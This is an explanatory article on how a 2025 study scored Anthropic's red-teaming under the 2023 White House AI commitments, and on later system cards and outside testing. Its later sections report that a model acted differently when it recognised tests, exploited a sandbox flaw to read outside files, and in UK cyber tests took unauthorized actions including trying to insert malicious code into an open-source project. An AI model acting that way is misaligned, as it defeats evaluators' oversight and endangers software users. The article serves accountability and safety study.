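# Anthropic's red-teaming score in the 2025 study of the White House AI commitments

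## What did the companies promise, and how did the study score it?

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the AI promises they had made to the US government in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI were the only companies to get full marks for red-teaming.

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities. A tester might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, or check whether a model can break into a computer network. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, similarly defined the term as adversarial testing that tries to exploit a system's deficiencies. The testers can be the developer's own staff (internal red-teaming)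 or outsiders (external red-teaming).

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute. Eight more joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple was the last to join, on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

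Besides red-teaming, the commitments cover information sharing, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. They carry no penalties, and the companies said only that they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. On the day of the announcement, Fortune pointed out in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) that some pledges called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

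### The first commitment

Red-teaming heads the list. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised red-teaming both by their own staff and by outsiders, to look for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security, among other things. They also promised to develop a detailed red-teaming regime that draws on independent domain experts, and to use it for all major public releases of new models within scope. In designing that regime they would give "significant attention" to five risk areas:

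- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes weapons easier to develop or acquire
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding or exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of a model's interaction with other systems and its use of tools, including any capacity to control physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

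Nuclear weapons are not in the first item, although Wang and colleagues include them when they summarize the commitment. A little further down, the companies also agree to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures publicly in transparency reports. That promise is relevant to how fair the scoring was.

The text sets no minimum number of testers or hours, no standard for an expert's independence, and no test result that should stop a release. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about the commitments in general, using the example that it is unclear how much red-teaming the White House wanted.

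Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, the first commitment did not require any company to red-team a model it had already released, or a new one weaker than the best on the market.

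The wording changed when the second group of companies signed in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text they signed, covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself has produced. It requires attention to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualifier the July text lacks. That is a sensible concession to a company like Adobe, whose main AI product generates images. Wang and colleagues nevertheless used the July wording to test risk coverage at all 16 companies. They therefore held the eight September companies to a stricter promise than the one those companies made, but Anthropic's score is unaffected because it signed in July.

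### The authors and the versions

Researchers at three universities wrote the study, though people often call it Stanford's. Jennifer Wang was at Brown, Kayla Huang at Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. Klyman completed the work there before going into government.

Wang and colleagues posted a preprint on 11 August 2025 and a revision on 24 September. An abridged version appeared on 15 October in the proceedings of AIES 2025, a conference on AI, ethics and society run by two computing associations, the AAAI and the ACM. It refers readers to the preprint for the full paper. The September and October versions describe the same method, but some of the overall scores differ. The longer version is more useful for tracing a particular score because its appendices contain the scoring criteria and a short justification for each decision.

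### From promises to marks

The White House commitments include no standard for deciding whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven per commitment, each using wording from the White House text. They gave each company a 1 or 0 on each indicator, following the approach of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a 2023 scorecard of how open AI developers are about their models. They preferred yes-or-no scores because narrow questions leave less to a scorer's judgment, but they concede that such scores can leave out valuable information.

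Three of the indicators concern red-teaming.

| Indicator | What the company had to show |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | It distinguishes internal from external red-teaming, and its internal work covers at least misuse, societal risks and national security |
| External red-teaming | It runs a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming, and describes what the outside team is for and what it does; a bug bounty (payment for reporting flaws) is not enough |
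| Coverage of risks | Its red-teaming covers all the risk areas in the commitment |

Some of these conditions go beyond the White House text, which does not require a company to report its internal and external testing separately. The authors present the criteria as their interpretation of what the commitments were for. They developed the criteria as they went along, refining them when the scorers disagreed.

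A company's red-teaming score is the share of these three indicators that it passed, so it can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The overall score is the share of all 30 indicators that the company passed. Each indicator counts equally, so red-teaming makes up a tenth of the overall score and public reporting, which has seven indicators, makes up almost a quarter. When a commitment did not apply to a company, the company generally got the marks by default. For example, a developer with no audio or image models automatically passed the watermarking indicators.

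The authors set out to use only evidence that the companies had deliberately published, and ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They reasoned that this treats companies more equally, since each one controls what it discloses. They did not follow the rule strictly, as they cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, for some marks on information sharing. The cut-off for evidence was 31 December 2024.

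The authors first collected by hand the main documents in which each company describes its practices: blog posts, transparency reports, research papers, product policies, safety frameworks and model cards (developers' published reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks). They then ran a script that used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and requested links. The authors checked each linked document for relevance, and describe the automated search as a supplement to the manual one. They reviewed hundreds of documents in total. They do not claim to have found everything, largely because companies take pages down or place them several layers deep in their websites.

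For indicators that depend on a particular model, the study scored each company's flagship, the model the authors judged its most prominent or capable at the end of 2024. Anthropic's was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new).

### How far the scorers agreed

The study scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 marks. Two authors independently assigned all 480 marks and backed each one with a source and a quotation. Where they differed, all four authors discussed the case until they settled on a final mark.

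The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement" and attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording and the varying level of detail in the companies' documents.

The percentage flatters the scoring somewhat. Two people who each have only two marks to choose from will agree fairly often by luck. Kappa, a standard statistic for this situation, corrects for that by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the scorers achieved:

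kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The study reports an agreement rate of 75.6% but no kappa, though its other figures allow a rough illustration. About 53% of the final marks were 1s. If both scorers had given 1s at random at that rate, both would have given a 1 in 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%, of cases and a 0 in 0.47 × 0.47, or 22%. They would then have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, so kappa would be (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.5.

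The scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. By a common rule of thumb, that is "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" agreement starts a little above 0.6. Kappa does not depend much on the assumed rate of 1s, and would still be about 0.49 if both scorers had given 1s 60% of the time.

The scores are still usable with a kappa of 0.5, because the researchers reviewed every disagreement. But 117 of the 480 marks, nearly one in four, were open enough to interpretation that two careful readers first scored them differently. A single mark therefore deserves less confidence than an average over many, and a red-teaming score is made of just three. The agreement rate also covers all 30 indicators together, so it doesn't show whether the red-teaming indicators were among the easier ones to score.

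### What a 0 and a 1 mean

The main objection to the design is that scores depend on what companies publish. A company gets a 1 for a part of its commitment if the search found company documents good enough to show that it had met that part, and a 0 if there were no relevant documents or they were too thin. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing therefore gets the same 0 as one that never tests. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and still scored 0 for internal red-teaming, because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

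A score of 1 can also mislead, because it rests on the company's own account of what it did. The researchers did not inspect test records or interview the testers, and their rules excluded outside analysis that might have contradicted the company's account.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence, and that some have good reasons for silence, such as security or agreements with governments. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these commitments with great publicity and have spoken in favor of transparency. They add that companies could probably publish more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

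The study understates this defense for red-teaming. The first commitment includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures, although according to the study, companies promised to make information public only under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. A signatory that red-teamed an in-scope model but published nothing about how it did so broke part of the first commitment, and a 0 is not an unreasonable score.

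A promise to disclose makes it fair to penalize silence, but it doesn't make the disclosures behind the 1s accurate. Wang and colleagues seem to agree, since they want future commitments to come with disclosures the public can verify, and they criticize companies for claiming to have met commitments without offering proof. Anthropic has no 0s in red-teaming, so its score there depends entirely on what its own documents show.

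## What score did Anthropic get, and on what evidence?

Anthropic passed all three red-teaming indicators, for a score of 100%, but the evidence the scorers cited is weaker than that score suggests. They based two of the marks on the same blog post and the third mainly on a biology project that Anthropic had nearly finished when it made the commitments. Other documents that Anthropic published before the cut-off support the marks better.

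### Internal red-teaming

Wang and colleagues passed Anthropic on this indicator because it had described red-teaming its own systems before deployment in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. They cited a post on Anthropic's website. Plushcap's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), an entry in a catalog of company blogs, dates the post to 12 June 2024 and gives its length as 1,981 words.

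The post is a survey of methods. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's AI red team methods a needed first step* quotes Anthropic's own description of it as "an overview of some of the red teaming methods we have explored". A fuller secondhand account comes from Moen (2024), in *Anthropic Explores Challenges and Methods in AI Red Teaming*, who summarized the post section by section. The methods include:

- "policy vulnerability testing", in which Anthropic and outside experts probe a model in depth on subjects covered by its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude
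- "frontier threats" red-teaming for national security risks, which Anthropic runs on both the public versions of its models and non-commercial ones
- a project with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay
- automated red-teaming, in which one model generates attacks and Anthropic then trains a model to resist them

Before releasing the Claude 3 models, Anthropic also tested how they handled images, looking at risks such as fraud, extremism and threats to child safety, according to VentureBeat.

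These methods cover the three required areas. The required distinction between internal and external work is harder to find. In Moen's summary, the post sorts red-teaming by method rather than by who does it, and several of the methods involve outsiders. The scorers denied Stability AI the same mark partly because it had not made this distinction, so they were somewhat generous to Anthropic here.

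Anthropic's later *Model Card Addendum*, from October 2024, strengthens the case for the score. It covers the company's flagship model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and separates "first party" from "independent third party" red-teaming. Anthropic's own safety teams tested the model in fourteen policy areas and six languages, with particular attention to elections, child safety, cyberattacks, hate and discrimination, and violent extremism. The addendum therefore documents internal red-teaming of a named model, whereas the June post mainly shows that Anthropic had a set of methods. Neither Moen nor VentureBeat reports any testing hours, numbers of testers or test results from the post.

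### External red-teaming

The external mark requires a structured exercise and an account of what the outsiders did. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the mark because it had worked with outside biosecurity experts and had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023.

*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, which Anthropic posted on 26 July 2023, describes the biosecurity work. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with the experts, testing whether its model would produce harmful biological information, such as help with designing or acquiring biological weapons. For one person, 150 hours is just under four weeks of full-time work.

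Anthropic started with the experts' view of what information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be to cause harm. The experts learned how to question the model and get past its safeguards. They worked through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that Anthropic applies to its public products. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities because it wanted a repeatable procedure.

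The project found that leading models could sometimes produce detailed, accurate and useful knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied, but not all, and larger models showed signs of being more capable. Anthropic thought the added danger was probably small at the time but growing fast, and might become real within two or three years. It also reported that changes to training reduced harmful outputs, and that filters made it harder to gather the many correct pieces of information an attacker would need. Anthropic withheld the details as highly sensitive, and did not name the experts or the model version.

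This project fits the criterion well, since the outside experts had a defined role and Anthropic explained what they did. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic kept its promise, because it covered only biology and Anthropic called it a test project. Nearly all of the work also took place before the White House announcement on 21 July 2023, so the commitments can't have been the reason for it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done under a commitment, partly so that the public can tell whether the commitment changed their behavior.

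The Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge adds little evidence. Participants at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tested models from Anthropic and seven other organizations on a platform that Scale AI had built, according to VentureBeat. By Moen's account, Anthropic presented such events as a way for a broader cross-section of society to test systems that are already public. That is useful, but it falls far short of having independent experts examine a model before release. Anthropic itself thought open events offered much more breadth than depth, according to Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024).

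The scorers still accepted the challenge as the only evidence for the external mark at Scale AI and Stability AI. Anthropic didn't need the challenge, because the biosecurity project alone met the criterion.

The sentence of the commitment behind this indicator also includes a promise to advance red-teaming research, which the criterion leaves out. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* reports that the company had supported this research by releasing red-teaming data for other developers to use, including one dataset with hundreds of thousands of downloads.

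### Coverage of the five risk areas

The coverage indicator, which requires red-teaming in all five of the commitment's risk areas, is the hardest of the three. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed it.

Wang and colleagues state in the body of their paper that Anthropic's exercises addressed all of these areas. In their narrower justification for the mark, they credit Anthropic with red-teaming "in the domains of national security, CBRN, trust and safety", and cite the June 2024 post again. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "trust and safety" is the industry's name for work against abuse of a product. The justification doesn't include tool use or self-replication, and Amazon did not get the same mark because those two areas were missing.

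Two other documents help fill the gap. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, covers the first version of that model. The October addendum covers the upgraded version, which is the flagship. The scorers cited a "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum" for several other marks, so they had access to at least one of the two.

| Risk area | Cited post, as Moen summarizes it | The two addenda | Where the mark holds |
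|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | CBRN threats | Tests of CBRN knowledge and of help to non-experts | On the cited post |
| Cyber capabilities | Cybersecurity | Security challenges on finding and exploiting flaws | On the cited post |
| System interaction and tool use | Not named | Red-teaming of the model's use of computers | On another document, for software only |
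| Self-replication | Only "autonomous AI risks" | Coding tests and an outside look at autonomy | Not clearly on the post or the June addendum; probably on another document |
| Societal risks | Trust and safety testing | Policy red-teaming, including hate and discrimination | On the cited post in general terms; more specifically on the October addendum |

Some of these entries are measurements of what a model can do, not attempts to provoke bad behavior. They still count because red-teaming includes looking for dangerous abilities.

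The evidence for the CBRN and cyber rows is straightforward. In June 2024, Anthropic ran automated tests of the model's CBRN knowledge and measured how much the model improved non-experts' performance on related tasks. For cyber risks, it used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. The model did not cross any of the "thresholds of concern" that Anthropic had set in advance. If it had, Anthropic planned to convene a council of staff and outside experts.

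The evidence matches the commitment less closely on societal risks. The commitment gives bias and discrimination as examples, and Moen's summary names neither. The summary does describe testing with outside experts for risks that could harm society, and the October addendum lists hate and discrimination among the areas Anthropic tested. A reasonable scorer could pass Anthropic on societal risks based on the post alone.

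Tool use is different because the best evidence did not yet exist when Anthropic wrote the post. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (22 October 2024) announced the launch of a test version of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic red-teamed the feature for potential abuse and identified risks such as creating accounts and distributing content on a large scale, but judged none of them imminent. It also built tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions meant to change its intended behavior, and advised customers to limit the model's access to sensitive data and the internet.

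That is direct evidence about system interaction. The commitment also mentions a model's capacity to control physical systems, but the computer-use tasks Anthropic described involve websites and other software.

The evidence is weakest for the self-replication row. "Autonomous AI risks" could include a model copying itself, but it could equally mean a model doing long tasks without supervision. Under a different indicator, Wang and colleagues credit the Claude 3.5 addendum with results on "autonomous replication and adaption", a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The June addendum, whose title matches their citation, contains no such test. Anthropic assessed autonomy by checking whether the model could write code of the quality expected from a software engineer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also did an "initial exploration" of abilities relevant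 to autonomy. Coding skill would help a model copy itself, but a coding test measures that risk only indirectly.

The scorers may have meant a different part of the documentation. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, to which it added both addenda, includes the catastrophic-risk assessments that its safety policy required. If the replication results come from there, they concern the Claude 3 models and not the flagship. Anthropic did not repeat its full set of catastrophic-risk tests for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It said that the model had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency) that would trigger them, and that it had already run them on Claude 3 Opus.

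A strict scorer relying only on the cited post should therefore have given Anthropic a 0 for coverage, which would have made its red-teaming score 67% and lowered its overall score from 80% to 77%. But the study's question was whether Anthropic's public documents showed coverage by the end of 2024, and taken together they probably did, except for control of physical systems. The mark is defensible if a scorer doesn't require that part of the tool-use item, but the written justification for it is inadequate.

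### Does the evidence fit the flagship model?

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) almost fifteen months after its post on biosecurity. In between, it released the Claude 3 family and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The biosecurity project therefore can't show that outsiders tested the flagship.

The study's rules allowed the older evidence because the red-teaming criteria do not mention a specific model. The commitment is more demanding than the criteria because it covers all major public releases of new models within scope.

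Whether the flagship was within scope depends on the meaning of "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The flagship was clearly stronger than Claude 2, one of the White House's examples of that frontier. If the frontier moves as new models come out, it is less clear that the flagship was within scope. Anthropic reported the best results to date on several benchmarks, including 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, up from a previous best of 45.2%. But it left OpenAI's o1 models out of its comparison tables, saying that they spend much longer computing before they answer.

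In the June addendum, Anthropic described its White House commitment, along with two later international ones, as a promise to do "targeted testing prior to any major model release". That covers more models than the July 2023 text strictly requires, but "targeted testing" is a more modest description than the commitment's "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime.

By the cut-off, Anthropic had disclosed several kinds of outside testing for the flagship. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to evaluate advanced AI, tested it jointly before release. Anthropic also worked with METR on an independent assessment and reported third-party red-teaming of the computer-use feature. The UK institute had earlier tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its June release, and shared the results with its US counterpart.

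This is better evidence of external red-teaming before a major release than either item Wang and colleagues cited. They mentioned Anthropic's agreement with the US institute, but used it to score Anthropic on sharing information with government.

The October addendum, however, would not clearly have passed on its own. The criterion requires a description of the outside team's role and activities, and Anthropic named the institutes and METR as the flagship's outside testers without explaining what they had tried or found. The 2023 post has the necessary detail but covers an older model and a single risk. Anthropic's mark for external red-teaming is sound if the two documents count together, but more doubtful if one document has to meet the whole criterion.

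### Publishing the results

The study has a separate indicator for whether a company publishes the results of the adversarial testing it used to judge a model fit for release. That indicator belongs to the sixth commitment, on public reporting, so it does not affect the red-teaming score. Amazon failed this indicator because it had reported its red-teaming methods but not the results.

Wang and colleagues scored Anthropic as passing and credited it with publishing the results of "multimodal policy red teaming" in the Claude 3.5 addendum. Their citation again matches the title of the June document, but the results are in the October one. Anthropic reported there that the upgraded model's overall harm rates were similar to its predecessor's but slightly better, and that the model still struggled with some nuanced or creative requests.

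Anthropic described this result in words, without giving the harm rates, so a reader can't tell how large the improvement was. The same addendum gives figures for a related test of how often the models refused requests. The upgraded model correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless prompts in the same collection, down from 11.0%. Refusal rates and harm rates measure different things, so the improvement in harm rates and the drop in correct refusals can both be accurate.

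## What do later disclosures and outside assessments show?

Anthropic has disclosed much more about its red-teaming since the study's cut-off at the end of 2024. Its system cards, formerly called model cards, report some of what outside testers found as well as who they were. But Anthropic still controls much of what those testers can see and publish. In September 2026, the White House also tried to influence who could test Anthropic's models.

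### From Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5

In its October 2024 addendum, Anthropic named outside testers but did not explain what they tried. It gave more detail in September 2025, when it said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the researchers also tried to get around early safeguards, and that Anthropic changed its defenses in response to their findings.

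Anthropic was less forthcoming when another organization, the Future of Life Institute, asked about its main 2025 model, Claude Opus 4. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* collected information for a panel of independent experts who judge AI companies' safety efforts. Six of its 34 questions were about external testing before release. In one, the institute asked companies to list the organizations that had tested their most capable public model and the risks each had covered. Anthropic replied with links to its system cards and its transparency hub, a website about its safety practices. The institute allowed companies to cite public documents, but this answer left the panel to compile the list.

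By June 2026 Anthropic was red-teaming its safeguards as well as its models. It had released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for approved organizations and Claude Fable 5 with stronger protections. When classifiers (automatic filters) detect that someone is using Fable 5 for cyber work, a weaker model takes over. Anthropic reported internal and external red-teaming of these cyber safeguards in the system card. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people intent on harm, so it matters a great deal whether the protections work.

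### What did Anthropic test in its newest models?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest pair on 9 November. The two again share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the system card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Readers can use the contents list and extracts he published to compare the card with the five risk areas in the 2023 commitment.

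| Risk area | Testing reported for the 5.2 models | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Exercises with expert teams, including biologists | No heading on radiological risks |
| Cyber capabilities | A separate chapter | No obvious gap in the headings |
| System interaction and tool use | A chapter on models acting as agents, with tests of prompt injection | No heading on control of physical systems |
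| Self-replication | Assessments of autonomy, and tests of escape from closed environments | No heading on a model copying itself |
| Societal risks | Tests involving malicious influence campaigns | No heading on bias or discrimination |

Mowshowitz focuses on what is new in each card, so a missing heading doesn't prove that Anthropic skipped a test. In its transparency hub, Anthropic lists discrimination among the risks it assesses, so the card may cover bias under another heading. On physical systems, Anthropic mentions progress on robotics evaluations in its 5.2 announcement, but lists it as an achievement alongside a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

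The biology results are much more detailed than anything in Anthropic's 2023 post on biosecurity. Each participant worked on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

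The time savings are graders' estimates and participants' impressions, so they are less precise than they look. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached its next biology threshold, but wanted to know what result would have shown that it had. He also doubted that the method would catch a truly dangerous model in advance, and the commitment does not ensure this either.

Self-replication is still the hardest of the five areas to find. The current catastrophic-risk thresholds in Anthropic's transparency hub cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development. Like the coding tests of 2024, a test of AI research ability measures self-replication only indirectly. Anthropic's priorities have changed since 2023, and the White House list does not include automated research.

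### Does the model behave differently when tested?

Red-teaming is less informative if a model recognizes a test and changes its behavior. Anthropic looked for this in an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a concrete choice.

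Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, forum user cheema (2026) credited Anthropic for measuring this but complained that the system card's wording leaves it unclear how common the problem is, and that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of a test changes the model's behavior.

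The second complaint is more serious for interpreting red-teaming results. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, harm rates measured in testing will be too low. The size of that error can't be estimated from the 43% figure, which is a measure of how often awareness influenced a choice, not whether it made the choice better or worse. None of the study's three red-teaming indicators would detect the problem, because they cover only whether a company tests and what its tests include.

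### How much could outside testers see?

METR, the nonprofit that did an initial exploration of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's autonomy in 2024, evaluated at least three Anthropic models before release in the second half of 2026. Each time, it worked unpaid under an agreement to assess how well the models could do AI research. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

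METR (2026) could use Mythos 5.1 for ten business days through an API, the interface that developers use, and could see the model's reasoning. However, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It used its own tests only as a supplement.

Access to Opus 5.5 also lasted ten business days, and METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks. METR said that it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, and that its summary did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends). METR's involvement is therefore not a general safety approval.

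METR (2026) again had API access and some information from Anthropic when it assessed Mythos 5.2. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. These observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern a version that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

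All of this is much better documented than the outside testing of the study's flagship model, though it is narrow. AI research ability is not one of the five areas in the commitment, so METR's work is good evidence that Anthropic uses external testers but adds little evidence that the testing covers those areas.

In a separate project on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR had far more internal information, but Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

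METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. That is a reasonable compromise when the evidence is commercially sensitive, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He used the estimate to argue that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed one of its autonomy thresholds.

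Anthropic has also published problems found by outside testers. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, it reported that a partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a closed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

### The dispute over UK testing

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. In 2026 it recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, and 17 of them involved Mythos 5. Ticong describes one run in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

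The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so these numbers don't reflect ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and the model's behavior had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. In a later simulation, it found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behavior.

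Weeks after the institute reported the incident, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the decision led to fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations doesn't explain the decision, because the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5 under similar restrictions.

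*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that later in September, Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By then, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK testers until US officials had checked them. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported on 12 October that the two governments had resolved the matter. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. The system card for the 5.2 models has a section on the UK institute's tests, so the institute got access to at least one of them.

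The episode shows a weakness in both the commitment and the way the study scored it. Anthropic promised external red-teaming but did not commit to any particular tester, so it could leave out an experienced government institute and still cite METR's work on the same model. Under a yes-or-no indicator for external red-teaming, Anthropic would get the same score whether or not the UK institute tested the model, even though METR was studying AI research ability and the institute had recently found serious problems in cyber testing.

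### Why can Anthropic score 100% on one measure and a third on another?

A 2025 paper that rated AI companies' safety frameworks gave Anthropic the highest score, but it was only about a third of the available marks. A safety framework is a company's policy for managing severe risks. It sets out which dangers the company looks for, how it measures them, and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

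The two results are compatible because the red-teaming score records whether Anthropic passed three yes-or-no tests, while a framework rating concerns the quality of a policy that includes red-teaming as only one part.

An exercise can earn full credit as red-teaming even if the rules for acting on its results are vague, as the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 shows. It would count toward coverage under the study's criteria because Anthropic tested for the risk and reported the results. Someone judging the policy behind it would also need to know which result would trigger stronger protections, why that result is the right one, and who checks the decision. Mowshowitz couldn't find a clear answer to the first question.

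Anthropic came first or joint first on both measures, but a company can lead a weak field without doing well. Only the framework rating suggests that even the leading company still had much to improve.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent the card is and how far outsiders can verify it, but does not test the models. The 2025 study leaves a similar question open because it relies on company disclosures.

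### Does Anthropic still list the White House promise?

Anthropic's transparency hub has a page on its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues praised the page as a model for other companies but noted that it doesn't prove compliance. Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July 2026 and keeps archived versions going back to the first half of 2025.

The page describes Anthropic's practices by subject and names the commitments related to each. Under internal and external risk assessments, it lists a G7 code of conduct, two sets of commitments connected with the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the Trusted Tech Alliance. It doesn't cite the 2023 White House commitments under any subject, though it does cite a different White House initiative, on image-based sexual abuse.

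Anthropic still describes the red-teaming that the 2023 commitments called for, and their absence from these lists does not mean it has withdrawn from them. It reports using internal and external red-teaming, and names the UK institute, its US counterpart and METR as outside evaluators. It also gives more detail on societal risks than it did in 2024. It has worked with three organizations that study extremism to check its models' performance on that subject, and it used feedback from Thorn, a child-safety organization, to update its classifiers and train its models.

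The current page is worded more loosely than the original promise, though, listing red-teaming among the techniques Anthropic "may employ". It indicates that Anthropic does this kind of work, but doesn't mention that the company promised in 2023 to do it for every major release within scope.

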